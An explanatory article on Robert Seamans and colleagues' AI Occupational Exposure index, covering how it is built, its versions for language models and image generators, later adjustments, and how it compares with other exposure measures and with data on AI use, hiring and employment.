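# Robert Seamans on Measuring Occupational Exposure to AI and Language Models

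## How the AI Occupational Exposure index is built

Robert Seamans is a professor of management at New York University's Stern School of Business who studies how AI, robots and other new technologies affect firms and workers. With Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Manav Raj of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, he created the AI Occupational Exposure index, or AIOE. The index scores each of 774 US occupations on how closely the abilities used in that occupation relate to what AI does. The three published it in 2021 and adapted it to language models such as ChatGPT in 2023.

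In 2009, Seamans finished a doctorate in business administration at Berkeley and joined NYU Stern, according to his curriculum vitae (2026). He was senior economist for technology, innovation and competition policy at the White House Council of Economic Advisers in 2015 and 2016. He now directs Stern's Center for the Future of Management. Raj earned his doctorate at Stern in 2022, and Seamans served on his dissertation committee.

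When Felten, Raj and Seamans began this work, economists had good reason to think that AI would change many jobs but very little data on which ones. Their 2017 paper, *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, reviewed the best-known forecasts, which differed widely. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation. A report for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, started from the same judgments about tasks but allowed for differences between workers in the same occupation, and its estimate was 9%. Both studies tried to predict replacement, and both mixed AI with robotics.

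### Exposure, and the database behind it

Felten, Raj and Seamans measure exposure, which they define as how closely the abilities an occupation uses relate to what AI does. They take no position on whether AI will do a person's work (substitution) or help the person do it (augmentation). Earlier waves of automation did both, and which one happens depends on details of the job that an exposure score leaves out. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) uses telemarketing as an example. A language model could suggest replies suited to the customer while a telemarketer is on a call, or a bot could make the call alone. The exposure score would be the same either way, so a high score is not in itself a reason to expect layoffs.

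The occupational half of the data comes from O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes more than 800 occupations. It includes 52 human abilities, from oral comprehension and inductive reasoning to arm-hand steadiness and static strength, which are classed as cognitive, sensory, physical or psychomotor (control of movement). Georgieff and Hyee (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* that, unlike skills, abilities are usually not something people can acquire by training. For each occupation, O*NET rates the importance of every ability on a scale up to 5 and the level the job requires on a scale up to 7. Felten and his co-authors call the required level "prevalence".

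### The 2018 method looked backwards

Felten, Raj and Seamans presented the first version of the measure in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (2018). They estimated which occupational descriptions had changed most because of advances in AI between 2010 and 2015. Their December 2017 conference draft describes the steps.

They began with data from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit that was tracking AI progress in sixteen categories. They calculated a single rate of progress for each category. Image recognition, for instance, had eight metrics, which they put on a common scale, converted to rates of progress with a logarithmic function of the error rate, and combined. Real-time video games had the highest rate, at 0.271, followed by image recognition at 0.230. The rate was 0.013 for language modeling and 0.009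 for translation. They assigned zero to seven categories, including conversation and writing computer programs, because the EFF had little or no data on past progress in them.

A matrix then linked the AI categories to the 52 abilities. In the draft, this matrix was rough, based on the views of some computer science PhD students and the authors' own best estimates. The authors then weighted the effect on each ability by its importance and prevalence in an occupation and added up the results. Airline pilots, physicists and surgeons came out as the most affected occupations. Telemarketers were second from the bottom, just above models, probably because language modeling hardly counted and because occupations that draw on few abilities had little to add up.

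As a check, Felten and colleagues looked at which occupations the Bureau of Labor Statistics planned to redefine in 2018, reasoning that a job much changed by AI would need a new definition. Three of the ten most affected occupations (the two kinds of pilot, and surgeons) were due for a new definition, and none of the ten least affected were. Across all occupations the correlation was 0.0735, with a p-value of 0.0412. They took this as confirmation, but noted that the arbitrary scale of their score made the size of the coefficient hard to interpret. However, a correlation does not depend on the scale of either variable, and this one accounts for only about half of one percent of the variation in which definitions changed. Occupations get new definitions for many reasons, so a strong link was never likely, but the check lends the method only slight support.

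### The 2021 index, step by step

A 2019 working paper kept the backward-looking approach. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, made the measure forward-looking by dropping the rates of progress altogether, so an application of AI now counts in full however quickly it improved in the 2010s. They also began dividing each occupation's total by the sum of its ability weights, which drastically reordered the ranking. The index is forward-looking but has no dates in it. Its scores show which occupations, as O*NET described them in May 2020, use the abilities that common kinds of AI relate to.

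The construction starts from ten AI applications:

- abstract strategy games, such as chess and go
- real-time video games
- image recognition, meaning identifying the objects in a still image
- visual question answering, meaning recognising events, relationships and context in a still image
- image generation
- reading comprehension
- language modeling, which the EFF defines as "the ability to model, predict, or mimic human language"
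- translation
- speech recognition
- instrumental track recognition, meaning recognising instrumental music

Nine of these are the categories with measured progress in the 2017 draft, and the musical one is new. The authors chose applications for which the EFF had recorded progress from 2010 onward, and checked the choice by talking to experts. They do not claim the list is complete. It omits computer programming, and the EFF's tracking had slowed after 2017.

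Ten applications and 52 abilities make 520 pairs, and each pair needs a relatedness score between 0 and 1. To get these scores, Seamans and his coauthors surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The survey for the 2018–19 version of the measure had 200 respondents per application, according to the OECD economists Georgieff and Hyee. Respondents said whether an application, such as image recognition, could be used for an ability, such as peripheral vision. The score was the share who thought it could, so 120 out of 200 would give 0.6.

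Adding up an ability's ten relatedness scores gives the exposure of that ability:

Aⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the relatedness of application i to ability j, and the sum runs over the ten applications. The paper writes an ability's exposure as Aᵢⱼ, although it depends only on j. An ability that scored 0.5 with every application would have an exposure of 5.0, and the highest possible value is 10.

The exposure of an occupation is then a weighted average over its abilities:

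AIOEₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

Lⱼₖ is the prevalence of ability j in occupation k, Iⱼₖ is its importance there, and both sums run over the 52 abilities. The method first divides each rating by the maximum of its scale so that the two count equally. This has no effect in this formula because the same constants appear in the numerator and denominator and cancel.

O*NET's ratings for chief executives show how it works. The ratings in this table are real, but the ability exposures of 6, 5 and 1 are invented for illustration. A real score would use all 52 abilities.

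| Ability | Importance (of 5) | Prevalence (of 7) | Weight | Exposure (invented) | Weight × exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral comprehension | 4.5 | 4.88 | 0.627 | 6 | 3.76 |
| Oral expression | 4.38 | 5 | 0.626 | 5 | 3.13 |
| Static strength | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.253 | | 6.89 |

Dividing 6.89 by 1.253 gives a score of about 5.5, halfway between the exposures of the two speech abilities. Static strength has no weight in the job, so its low exposure does not lower the average.

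O*NET splits some occupations more finely than other government statistics do, so Felten, Raj and Seamans average its 832 occupations into 774. They then standardise the scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread. An average occupation scores 0, and one that is one SD above average scores 1. About half of all occupations therefore have negative scores, which means only that their exposure to AI is below average. *AIOE and Related Datasets* provides the scores, the full relatedness matrix and the code online.

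### What the division does

If the chief executive's job also required a lot of static strength, with a weight of 0.6, the total in the last column would rise from 6.89 to 7.49, although AI has little to do with lifting things. The average would fall from 5.5 to about 4.0. Without the division, any occupation that needs a broad range of abilities would look highly exposed just because there are more terms to add.

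Surgeons are the paper's main example. On the undivided total, they rank third of all occupations, at 3.28 SDs above the mean, and physicists rank fourth, at 3.14. Surgeons need abilities from all four families, while physicists rely heavily on a smaller set, mostly cognitive. After the division, physicists rank 61st, at 1.35 SDs above the mean, and surgeons fall to 387th, slightly below average. Both occupations were near the top of the 2017 ranking, which did not use the division, so at least part of that ranking reflected the breadth of jobs more than anything about AI.

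Apart from breadth, an occupation's score depends on how much the work relies on cognitive abilities. Surgeons and slaughterers both cut tissue and need manual dexterity, finger dexterity and a steady arm, but surgeons are at the 52nd percentile and slaughterers at the 2nd. Felten and colleagues attribute the gap to abilities such as deductive and inductive reasoning, ordering information and noticing that something is wrong, which matter a great deal in surgery but little in slaughtering.

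Non-cognitive abilities can matter too. Accountants and mathematical technicians both have 80% of their ability weight in cognitive abilities, against 56.8% for the median occupation, yet accountants are at the 99th percentile and the technicians at the 68th. The authors attribute the gap to the other 20%. For accountants, nine-tenths of it is sensory (sight, hearing, the perception of speech), and the respondents saw AI as more related to those abilities than to physical ones. For the technicians, only about half is sensory. A difference in less than 8% of the total weight is apparently enough to separate the two jobs by 31 percentile points. Office jobs must therefore sit close together on the underlying scale, so small differences in their ranks mean little.

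### The rankings

| Rank | Most exposed | Least exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genetic counselors | Dancers |
| 2 | Financial examiners | Aerobics and fitness instructors |
| 3 | Actuaries | Helpers of painters, paperhangers and plasterers |
| 4 | Purchasing agents | Reinforcing iron and rebar workers |
| 5 | Budget analysts | Textile and garment pressers |
| 6 | Judges and magistrates | Helpers of bricklayers, stonemasons and tile setters |
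| 7 | Procurement clerks | Dining room attendants and bartenders' helpers |
| 8 | Accountants and auditors | Fence builders |
| 9 | Mathematicians | Helpers of roofers |
| 10 | Judicial law clerks | Slaughterers and meat packers |

The left-hand column is nearly all white-collar work, much of it requiring an advanced degree, while the right-hand column is physical work done away from a desk. This fits the authors' aim of separating AI, which they treat as software, from robots that handle objects. So a job near the bottom of this list can still be open to automation by a machine.

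The authors calculate the AI Industry Exposure (AIIE) by averaging the occupational scores over the people employed in each industry, using 2019 employment figures. Securities and other investments have the highest exposure, followed by accounting, insurance funds and legal services. Support activities for crop production have the lowest, with services to buildings and dwellings just above. The AI Geographic Exposure (AIGE) averages the industry scores by local employment for each county and state. At the county level, exposure is high around the San Francisco Bay and along the corridor from Boston to Washington, and lower in most rural places, though a number of counties in Iowa are an exception. Because the AIGE uses national industry scores, it gives a bank's head office and its small-town branch the same exposure, whatever jobs people do in each. A researcher with staff records could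 avoid this by averaging the occupational scores within a single firm, which the authors recommend.

### How well the checks support it

The authors acknowledge that no accepted measure of exposure existed to compare theirs with. They ran four quantitative checks. First, they rebuilt the relatedness matrix using only respondents with graduate degrees, or with degrees in computer science or engineering, and it stayed consistent. Second, they varied the set of applications, and the scores changed little. Third, they compared the scores with online job advertisements and found a strong positive correlation between an occupation's AIOE and its use of AI skills. Fourth, they tried the index on different editions of O*NET and found it fairly stable over the short to medium term.

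Three of these are tests of stability. They show that the scores do not depend on one arbitrary choice, but not that the scores are right. In the second, the scores change little when the set of applications changes because respondents saw all ten applications as most related to cognitive and sensory abilities. If so, each application adds rather little to the others, and the index is close to a measure of how much of a job is thinking and perceiving.

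Only the job advertisements provide outside evidence, and they are an imperfect measure for a reason Georgieff and Hyee give in discussing such data generally. An insurer that wants AI to do part of its clerks' work will probably hire AI specialists, and its advertisements for clerks may never mention AI. A correlation with advertised AI skills therefore reflects where employers look for people who know AI more than whose work AI affects.

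The design has other limits, most of which the authors acknowledge. All ten applications count equally, so skill at chess and go matters as much as language modeling, and image recognition and visual question answering both count in full even though they overlap. The sum also ignores interactions. Speech recognition, translation and language modeling together could make a telephone interpreter, but the index only counts each one separately. The authors considered modeling such interactions infeasible because there are so many.

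The relatedness scores are lay opinion. Georgieff and Hyee note that the respondents' backgrounds are unknown and that they may not be AI experts, whereas Tolan and colleagues had specialists do the matching for a rival index. The check on respondents with technical degrees partly addresses this concern, but a computer science degree does not guarantee a good guess about whether AI can be used for, say, inductive reasoning. The respondents also gave their answers by 2021 at the latest, before ChatGPT was released.

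The scores are also purely relative. An occupation that scores 2 is not twice as exposed as one that scores 1, and no threshold marks where exposure becomes large. If AI became twice as capable at everything on the list, and every relatedness score doubled, the standardised scores would not change. The average occupation would still score 0, and genetic counselors would still rank first.

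## Adapting the index to language models and image generators

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in March 2023 Felten and colleagues published a version of the index for language models. They kept the survey answers and the O*NET ratings and changed a single step of the calculation, in which each AI application now gets a weight:

Aⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢⱼ

As before, xᵢⱼ is the relatedness of application i to ability j. The new term, αᵢ, is the weight on application i. In the 2021 index, all ten weights are in effect 1. In the language-modeling AIOE, language modeling has a weight of 1 and the other nine applications have 0, so an ability's exposure is its relatedness score with language modeling. The averaging over abilities is unchanged.

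Telemarketers rank first in exposure to language models, with a score of 1.926, though exposure does not mean that AI will replace them. College and university teachers take 14 of the top 20 places, led by teachers of English, foreign languages and history, whereas the original top 20 included only history teachers from this group. Among industries, legal services rises from fourth to first, accounting drops from second to ninth, and junior colleges enter the top 20.

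To compare the scores with pay, Felten and colleagues matched 708 occupations to 2021 wage data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, sorted them by exposure into 20 equal bins, and plotted each bin's average wage. Mean and median wages both rise strongly with exposure. The relation is looser for individual occupations than the plots suggest, because averaging within bins hides how much pay varies among similarly exposed jobs. Pay also rises with exposure in measures that aren't specific to language models. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared several exposure models, including the 2021 AIOE, and found a positive relation with salaries in those published since 2020.

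### What the 0.979 correlation means

The new scores correlate at 0.979 with the original ones because survey respondents linked most of the applications to the same cognitive abilities. The broad order of occupations barely changes, with desk work still at the top and manual work at the bottom.

Only four of the original top 20 occupations remain in the new top 20. Genetic counselors fall from 1st to 42nd, actuaries from 3rd to 132nd and mathematicians from 9th to 140th. The two versions can still have a correlation of 0.979 because office jobs have such similar scores. If both versions have a standard deviation of 1, that correlation implies that an occupation's two scores typically differ by about 0.2. Genetic counselors score 1.478 in the new version, and an occupation scoring 0.2 lower ranks 100th.

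Felten and colleagues present the weights as a way to adjust the index as AI capabilities change. But when only one application is left, its weight has no effect, because standardising the scores cancels it. The relatedness scores also predate ChatGPT, so the language-modeling AIOE reflects which abilities people associated with language software around 2021. It would rank occupations the same way for a very weak language model as for the best model of 2026.

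This matters more now that models write software and carry out long tasks as agents, using a browser and other programs. The 2023 ranking of 774 occupations places systems software developers 141st, computer programmers 180th, applications developers 211th and web developers 222nd. All are in the top 30%, but concierges (166th) and receptionists (175th) rank above programmers. By contrast, computer and mathematical occupations are the most exposed major group on the task-based scores of Eloundou and co-authors, according to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026).

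The same group comes first in an index by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*. They had language models rate how feasible it would be to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for good results. They argue that measuring the overlap between jobs and present AI capabilities misses what AI can learn to do. Data entry keyers score highest of any occupation in their index, since the work is digital, follows rules and is easy to check, but rank 343rd in the language-modeling AIOE. Typing figures from one document into another needs little reasoning or conversation, so an index of abilities ranks it low, although it is an obvious task to give an AI agent.

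The AIOE's broad ranking of occupations still holds up fairly well. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between the original AIOE and a new measure of exposure to agents, across 193 occupations. Some occupations rank very differently on the two measures. Postal service clerks, for example, are 16th on the AIOE but 159th on the new measure, which lowers the scores of jobs with interpersonal, regulatory or physical barriers to automation. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rewrote the definition of exposure for an agent that can plan, browse the web and use office software. They recommend re-estimating such indices as AI systems change. Re-estimating the AIOE would require at least a new survey, and probably a new list of applications.

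### Image generation

The same weights can be used to measure exposure to any one of the ten applications. *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, April 2023) applies them to image generation as well as language modeling. A short version, *Generative AI Requires Broad Labor Policy Considerations*, appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024. The rankings in the table below come from Seamans's 2024 slides, *Occupational Exposure to AI*, and the last column adds each image-related occupation's place in the language-modeling ranking.

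| Rank | Most exposed to language modeling | Most exposed to image generation | Language-modeling rank of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telemarketers | Interior designers | 218 |
| 2 | English language and literature teachers | Architects | 265 |
| 3 | Foreign language and literature teachers | Chemical engineers | 203 |
| 4 | History teachers | Art directors | 237 |
| 5 | Law teachers | Astronomers | 173 |
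| 6 | Philosophy and religion teachers | Mechanical drafters | 305 |
| 7 | Sociology teachers | Mining and geological engineers | 177 |
| 8 | Political science teachers | Civil engineers | 198 |
| 9 | Criminal justice teachers | Commercial and industrial designers | 275 |
| 10 | Sociologists | Film and video editors | 251 |

The top 20 lists have no occupation in common, so the choice of application can matter, even though keeping only language modeling changed the overall scores little. The relatedness scores differ between applications. For example, oral comprehension scores 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition.

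Designers, architects and drafters all produce images, so their high ranks make sense. But air traffic controllers rank 15th, construction managers rank 17th, and accounting is the third most exposed industry, although few people in these jobs produce images. They presumably score high because their work needs abilities that respondents connected with images, such as picturing how objects are arranged in space. A high score here means that a job requires abilities that image generators share, even though workers may have no use for the generated images.

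Exposure to both language models and image generators rises with an occupation's median salary, required education and use of creative abilities. Felten and colleagues define creativity as the weight of two abilities, originality and category flexibility (finding different ways to group things), among the 52 that O*NET rates. Exposure to both technologies is also higher in occupations with larger shares of women, White workers and Asian workers, and lower in those with larger shares of Black and Hispanic workers.

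The creativity result is weaker evidence than the other two because the same O*NET ratings go into both the index and the creativity measure. Originality and category flexibility are cognitive abilities, and jobs that rely on them tend to rely on other cognitive abilities too. If the respondents saw those abilities as related to generative AI, a positive correlation is almost automatic. The correlation with pay does not have this problem because salary data come from outside the index.

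### An index that follows AI progress

In *AI Unboxed and Jobs* (2024), Engberg, Görg and colleagues tried to restore the measured progress of AI, which the 2021 index had dropped. Their dynamic version of the index gives each occupation a score for every year from 2010 to 2023. It covers nine of the ten applications, leaving out musical track recognition for lack of data. According to DAIOE, the project's website, they measure progress in the nine using 140 benchmarks, standard tests that AI researchers use to compare systems.

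For each benchmark, Engberg and colleagues trace the best result achieved so far. They put the results on a logarithmic scale, so that halving an error rate counts as the same amount of progress whether it falls from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%. The average gain across an application's benchmarks is its progress for the year, yᵢₜ, and this takes the place of the fixed weight αᵢ:

zⱼₜ = Σᵢ yᵢₜ xᵢⱼ

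The result, zⱼₜ, is how much the exposure of ability j rose in year t. An occupation's gain for the year, wₒₜ, is the average of these increases across the abilities it uses, weighted by the same importance and level ratings as in the AIOE.

They then apply a discount for social work, on the assumption that AI will find it harder to replace. O*NET rates six social skills, such as persuasion and instructing, and from these each occupation gets a value sₒ, which is 1 for the most social occupation. The final gain for the year is:

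[wₒₜ × (3 − sₒ) ÷ (3 − s_min)]²

Here s_min is the value for the least social occupation. The number 3 follows from a parameter that Engberg and colleagues chose, and a larger parameter value would shrink the discount. With their choice, the most social occupation loses 31% of its gain before squaring and about half after squaring. The index is the sum of the yearly gains since 2010.

The 2018 scores of the dynamic index have a correlation of 0.841 with the AIOE, and most of the disagreement is over occupations that require social skills. With cognitive and physical abilities held constant, an occupation that requires the highest level of social skills scores about 1 SD higher on the AIOE than one that requires none, but about 3 SD lower on the dynamic index. Clergy, chief executives and counselling psychologists are the three most social occupations, so this lowers their dynamic scores the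 most. Proofreaders have the highest dynamic score in 2023, followed by mathematicians, mathematical technicians, statisticians and technical writers. In *Who is Afraid of AI?* (2026), Engberg, Görg and colleagues also list software developers, data analysts and translators among the highly exposed.

Because the scores accumulate, they can show exposure rising over time, which standardised scores cannot. But only the pace of progress varies from year to year. The links between applications and abilities are fixed, and Engberg and colleagues took them from the 2018 version of the matrix, which they describe as the judgement of four computer scientists. Some results are odd, such as poets, lyricists and creative writers being the occupation most exposed to image generation. The social discount is also an assumption not based on data about AI, and it accounts for much of the difference between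 this ranking and the AIOE.

A European Commission working paper, *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), takes a similar approach with 352 benchmarks and data up to 2024. It reports that exposure rose exponentially in every occupational category. But it weights benchmarks by how much research they attract, so part of that rise may reflect researchers' attention more than what the systems can do.

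### Separating help from replacement

Telemarketers and lawyers have similar AIOE scores, but few people would expect AI to affect them in the same way. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), adjusted the index to reflect this. Their complementarity-adjusted AIOE, or C-AIOE, lowers an occupation's exposure according to how likely AI is to support the worker:

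C-AIOE = AIOE × (1 − (θ − θ_min))

The measure of complementarity, θ, lies between 0 and 1. It is the plain average of six components, which Pizzinelli and colleagues built from O*NET's descriptions of working conditions and training:

- communication, meaning face-to-face discussion and public speaking
- responsibility for results and for other people's health
- physical conditions, meaning outdoor work and closeness to others
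- criticality, meaning how serious errors are and how often and how freely the worker makes decisions
- routine, where unstructured work with little existing automation scores high
- education and training

The idea is that people will be slow to let AI act alone where a mistake could kill someone, and that long training gives workers a chance to learn how to use it. Hand cutters and trimmers have the lowest θ, 0.31, and oral and maxillofacial surgeons have the highest, 0.78. If both had a raw exposure of 6, the cutters and trimmers would stay at 6 and the surgeons would fall to 6 × 0.53, or about 3.2. The formula needs raw scores, which are positive. Standardised scores are negative for below-average occupations, so the formula would move them up towards zero, and high complementarity would make those jobs look more exposed.

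The adjustment changes which office workers look most at risk. Managers are about as exposed as clerical workers on the AIOE, but they have much higher complementarity, so clerical jobs end up with the highest C-AIOE. Pizzinelli and colleagues also split occupations at the median of each measure and found that 29.7% of workers in the United States and 32% in the United Kingdom are in jobs with high exposure and low complementarity. These jobs are spread fairly evenly across the earnings distribution, whereas jobs with high exposure and high complementarity are concentrated near the top. The best-paid workers are therefore not necessarily the most at risk, even though exposure tends to rise with pay.

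The IMF has also used this division for global figures. In slides for the fund, Melina (2024) put about 40% of workers worldwide and 60% of those in advanced economies in high-exposure occupations. These percentages depend on setting the threshold at the median occupation, and a higher threshold would lower them. Pizzinelli and colleagues caution that a relative index cannot show how many workers are exposed overall.

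Their measure of complementarity uses no data on how AI has affected any job. They chose 11 of O*NET's 57 working conditions by their own judgement. They also acknowledge that a worker in a highly complementary occupation could still lose out by not learning to use AI. They expect the adjustment to matter less as AI becomes more reliable and people trust it with more, so they propose multiplying θ − θ_min by a weight between 0 and 1 that would shrink as the obstacles to leaving AI unsupervised disappear. At a weight of 0, the C-AIOE equals the AIOE, which gives lawyers and telemarketers similar scores.

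## Testing exposure scores against AI use, hiring and employment

When Felten, Raj and Seamans published the AIOE, their only outside evidence for it came from job advertisements. Economists have since compared it with other exposure scores, a survey of who uses AI at work, and records of hiring, pay and unemployment.

### Do the scores measure AI?

The AIOE works from the abilities a job requires. Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors work from its tasks instead. For each task in O*NET, they ask whether access to a large language model could cut the time it takes by at least half. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, a study for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, set out the four possible answers:

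- E0: the model would save little or no time
- E1: the model alone would halve the time
- E2: the model would halve the time only with extra software built on top of it
- E3: the worker would need an image generator as well

Eloundou and co-authors prefer a version called β, which counts each E1 task as one and each E2 or E3 task as half, then divides the total by the number of tasks. An occupation with 20 tasks, of which 8 are E1 and 6 are E2 or E3, would score (8 + 3) ÷ 20, or 0.55. People rated the tasks first, OpenAI's GPT-4 rated them separately, and their ratings agreed strongly.

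To score a job's exposure to AI, Michael Webb takes verb-noun pairs from AI patents and looks for the same pairs in job descriptions. A job scores high if inventors have patented AI for the tasks its workers do. AI advances that don't appear in patents don't affect the score.

These methods can disagree sharply about a single job. Mathematicians have the maximum Eloundou score of 1 in a table in Frank and colleagues' *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, but they rank only 140th in the language-modeling AIOE. Across 773 occupations, though, Rai (2026) found a correlation of 0.86 between the AIOE and the Eloundou score. In *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, Rai argues that the two are close because both largely measure how cognitive a job is.

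Rai compared the scores with simple indices of cognitive and manual ability. The AIOE has a correlation of 0.85 with the cognitive index and −0.91 with the manual index. The Eloundou score has correlations of 0.70 and −0.83. The AIOE result is not very surprising, because its survey respondents linked all ten AI applications mainly to cognitive and sensory abilities. Rai finds that a single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation in those applications. The Eloundou result is more informative because that score uses no ability ratings.

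Any accurate score would place cognitive jobs near the top, because language models work with words, numbers and arguments. But this makes it hard for economists to use a score to isolate the effect of AI. Comparing jobs with high and low AIOE scores is close to comparing office work with manual work, and since 2020 office workers have also been through a pandemic hiring boom and its end, a sharp rise in interest rates, and the spread of remote work. The comparison captures the effects of all these changes along with any effect of AI.

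Rai recommends holding cognitive content constant. When he does, the relation between exposure and pay turns from positive to negative for both scores, which suggests that the higher pay of exposed occupations has more to do with cognitive work in general than with AI. But if AI affects jobs because they are cognitive, this correction also removes part of AI's effect. It also leaves little variation in the AIOE to study, because the manual index alone accounts for about 83% of it.

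Webb's score is nearly uncorrelated with the other two (0.03 and −0.03) and only weakly correlated with cognitive content (0.13). It therefore avoids the problem of closely tracking cognitive content, though Rai notes that his comparison doesn't show that it measures AI exposure.

Scores that rely on a language model's judgement also vary with the model used. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* reports that when three leading models applied the same rubric to the same tasks, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 and agreement between models was as low as 57%. The estimated effect of AI on US counties went from significantly negative to insignificantly positive depending on the model. The AIOE doesn't have this problem, because its ratings come from people. The 2023 Eloundou scores are also ageing, and *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) warns that policy research continues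 to build on them while newer measures get little attention outside the research community.

### Do the scores predict who uses AI?

The best evidence on this comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Across the four rounds, nearly 14,000 respondents had jobs. Each worker gave their occupation, saw a list of the ten most important O*NET activities for it, and marked the ones they did and the ones generative AI regularly helped with. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

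Bick and colleagues then compared the share of users in each occupation with six exposure scores. Three are versions of the Eloundou score, which assume progressively more capable AI tools from α to ζ. Another is suitability for machine learning, an older score by Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock.

| Exposure score | Correlation with AI use | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
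| AIOE (2021) | 0.727 | 53% |
| Eloundou, ζ | 0.704 | 50% |
| Eloundou, β | 0.634 | 40% |
| Webb | 0.477 | 23% |
| Eloundou, α | 0.212 | 5% |
| Suitability for machine learning | 0.077 | 1% |

This is a good result for the AIOE. Its respondents had never seen ChatGPT, but their answers predict which occupations use such tools about five years later at least as well as ratings made with GPT-4. The AIOE's lead over ζ is too small to mean much. Webb's score, which avoids the overlap with cognitive content, predicts use less well, and a simple measure of how cognitive a job is might predict it about as well as the AIOE does.

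Bick and colleagues predicted each occupation's AI use from its exposure score, ζ, and compared the predictions with actual use. The biggest overestimates are mostly for clerical jobs. The score predicts that 54% of receptionists and information clerks use AI, but only 7.6% do. For medical secretaries the figures are 61% and 17%, and for data entry keyers 56% and 27%. Bick and colleagues suggest that standardised procedures, confidential data and a lack of technical skills limit AI use in these jobs. Use is higher than predicted among chief executives (80% against 52%) and special education teachers (71% against 39%), who have more freedom over how they work. Some of the gaps may be due to chance, since an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included. The 61% rate for construction equipment operators, for example, seems too high.

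The language-modeling AIOE has an error similar to those in ζ. It ranks receptionists as slightly more exposed than computer programmers, even though 81% of programmers use AI at work.

The scores are much worse at predicting whether an individual worker uses AI. Occupation explains only 17.6% of the variation among workers, and the AIOE explains 8.6%. The task explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, and adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%. An occupational score can't capture differences between people in the same job, some of whom use AI for much of their work while others don't use it at all.

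This kind of survey also detects augmentation better than substitution. If a company replaces its receptionists with a telephone bot, there are no receptionists left to report using AI. Low reported use in a highly exposed job could therefore mean either that AI isn't yet used for that work or that it has replaced the workers.

### Pay and hiring before ChatGPT

Felten, Raj and Seamans were among the first to look for effects of AI on work. Their 2019 working paper, *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, used the earlier, backward-looking version of the index, then called the AI Occupational Impact measure. On average, occupations more affected by AI had a small increase in wages and no change in employment. The link with wages came mainly from occupations that require more software skills. Among higher-income occupations, AI was strongly associated with growth in both wages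 and employment, so Felten, Raj and Seamans warned that it could widen the gap between well-paid and badly paid work.

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, studied individual workplaces using nearly all US online job vacancies for 2007 and for 2010 to 2018. They scored each workplace by the occupations it was hiring for in 2010–12, using Webb's measure, suitability for machine learning, and the earlier measure by Felten, Raj and Seamans. They left out information technology and business services, where many firms sell AI, to focus on firms that use it.

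On the Felten measure, workplaces with exposure one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between finance and mining, advertised 15% more AI jobs. Exposed workplaces also changed the skills they asked for and cut back their other hiring, mostly between 2014 and 2018, when AI recruitment was growing fastest. The fall in hiring held in every specification with the Felten measure and in most with Webb's, but not with the measure of suitability for machine learning.

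Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect of AI on employment or wages across occupations, or on employment across industries. They concluded that AI was still too small a part of the economy for its effects to be detectable at those levels. Their results fit the 2019 paper's finding on employment and show how an effect visible inside firms can disappear when averaged across an occupation.

### Unemployment and young workers since ChatGPT

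Eckhardt and Goldschlag looked for job losses in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. They mainly measured exposure with the AIOE, partly because its scores for abilities made it easier to match to the survey's occupation codes. They divided workers into five equal groups by exposure. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed.

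The most exposed workers were also the least likely to leave the labour force, and they were no more likely than before to change occupation or move to less exposed work. Unemployment rose slightly among young workers and recent graduates, whether or not their jobs were exposed.

Four other measures from three papers gave broadly similar results. On two of them, unemployment among the most exposed workers rose relative to everyone else, by about 0.2 percentage points on the GPT-4 version of the Eloundou score and 0.3 on a related score by Andrea Eisfeldt and co-authors. Eckhardt and Goldschlag note that these are the two measures that rely on a language model's ratings. They consider both differences very small.

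By contrast, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from the payroll company ADP up to September 2025. The August 2026 version extends the data to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. Its main exposure score is the GPT-4 version of Eloundou's β.

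In the new version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell about 11% after November 2022, while in the other three fifths it grew about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Brynjolfsson and colleagues changed their headline measure, so this 19% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 16%. On the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

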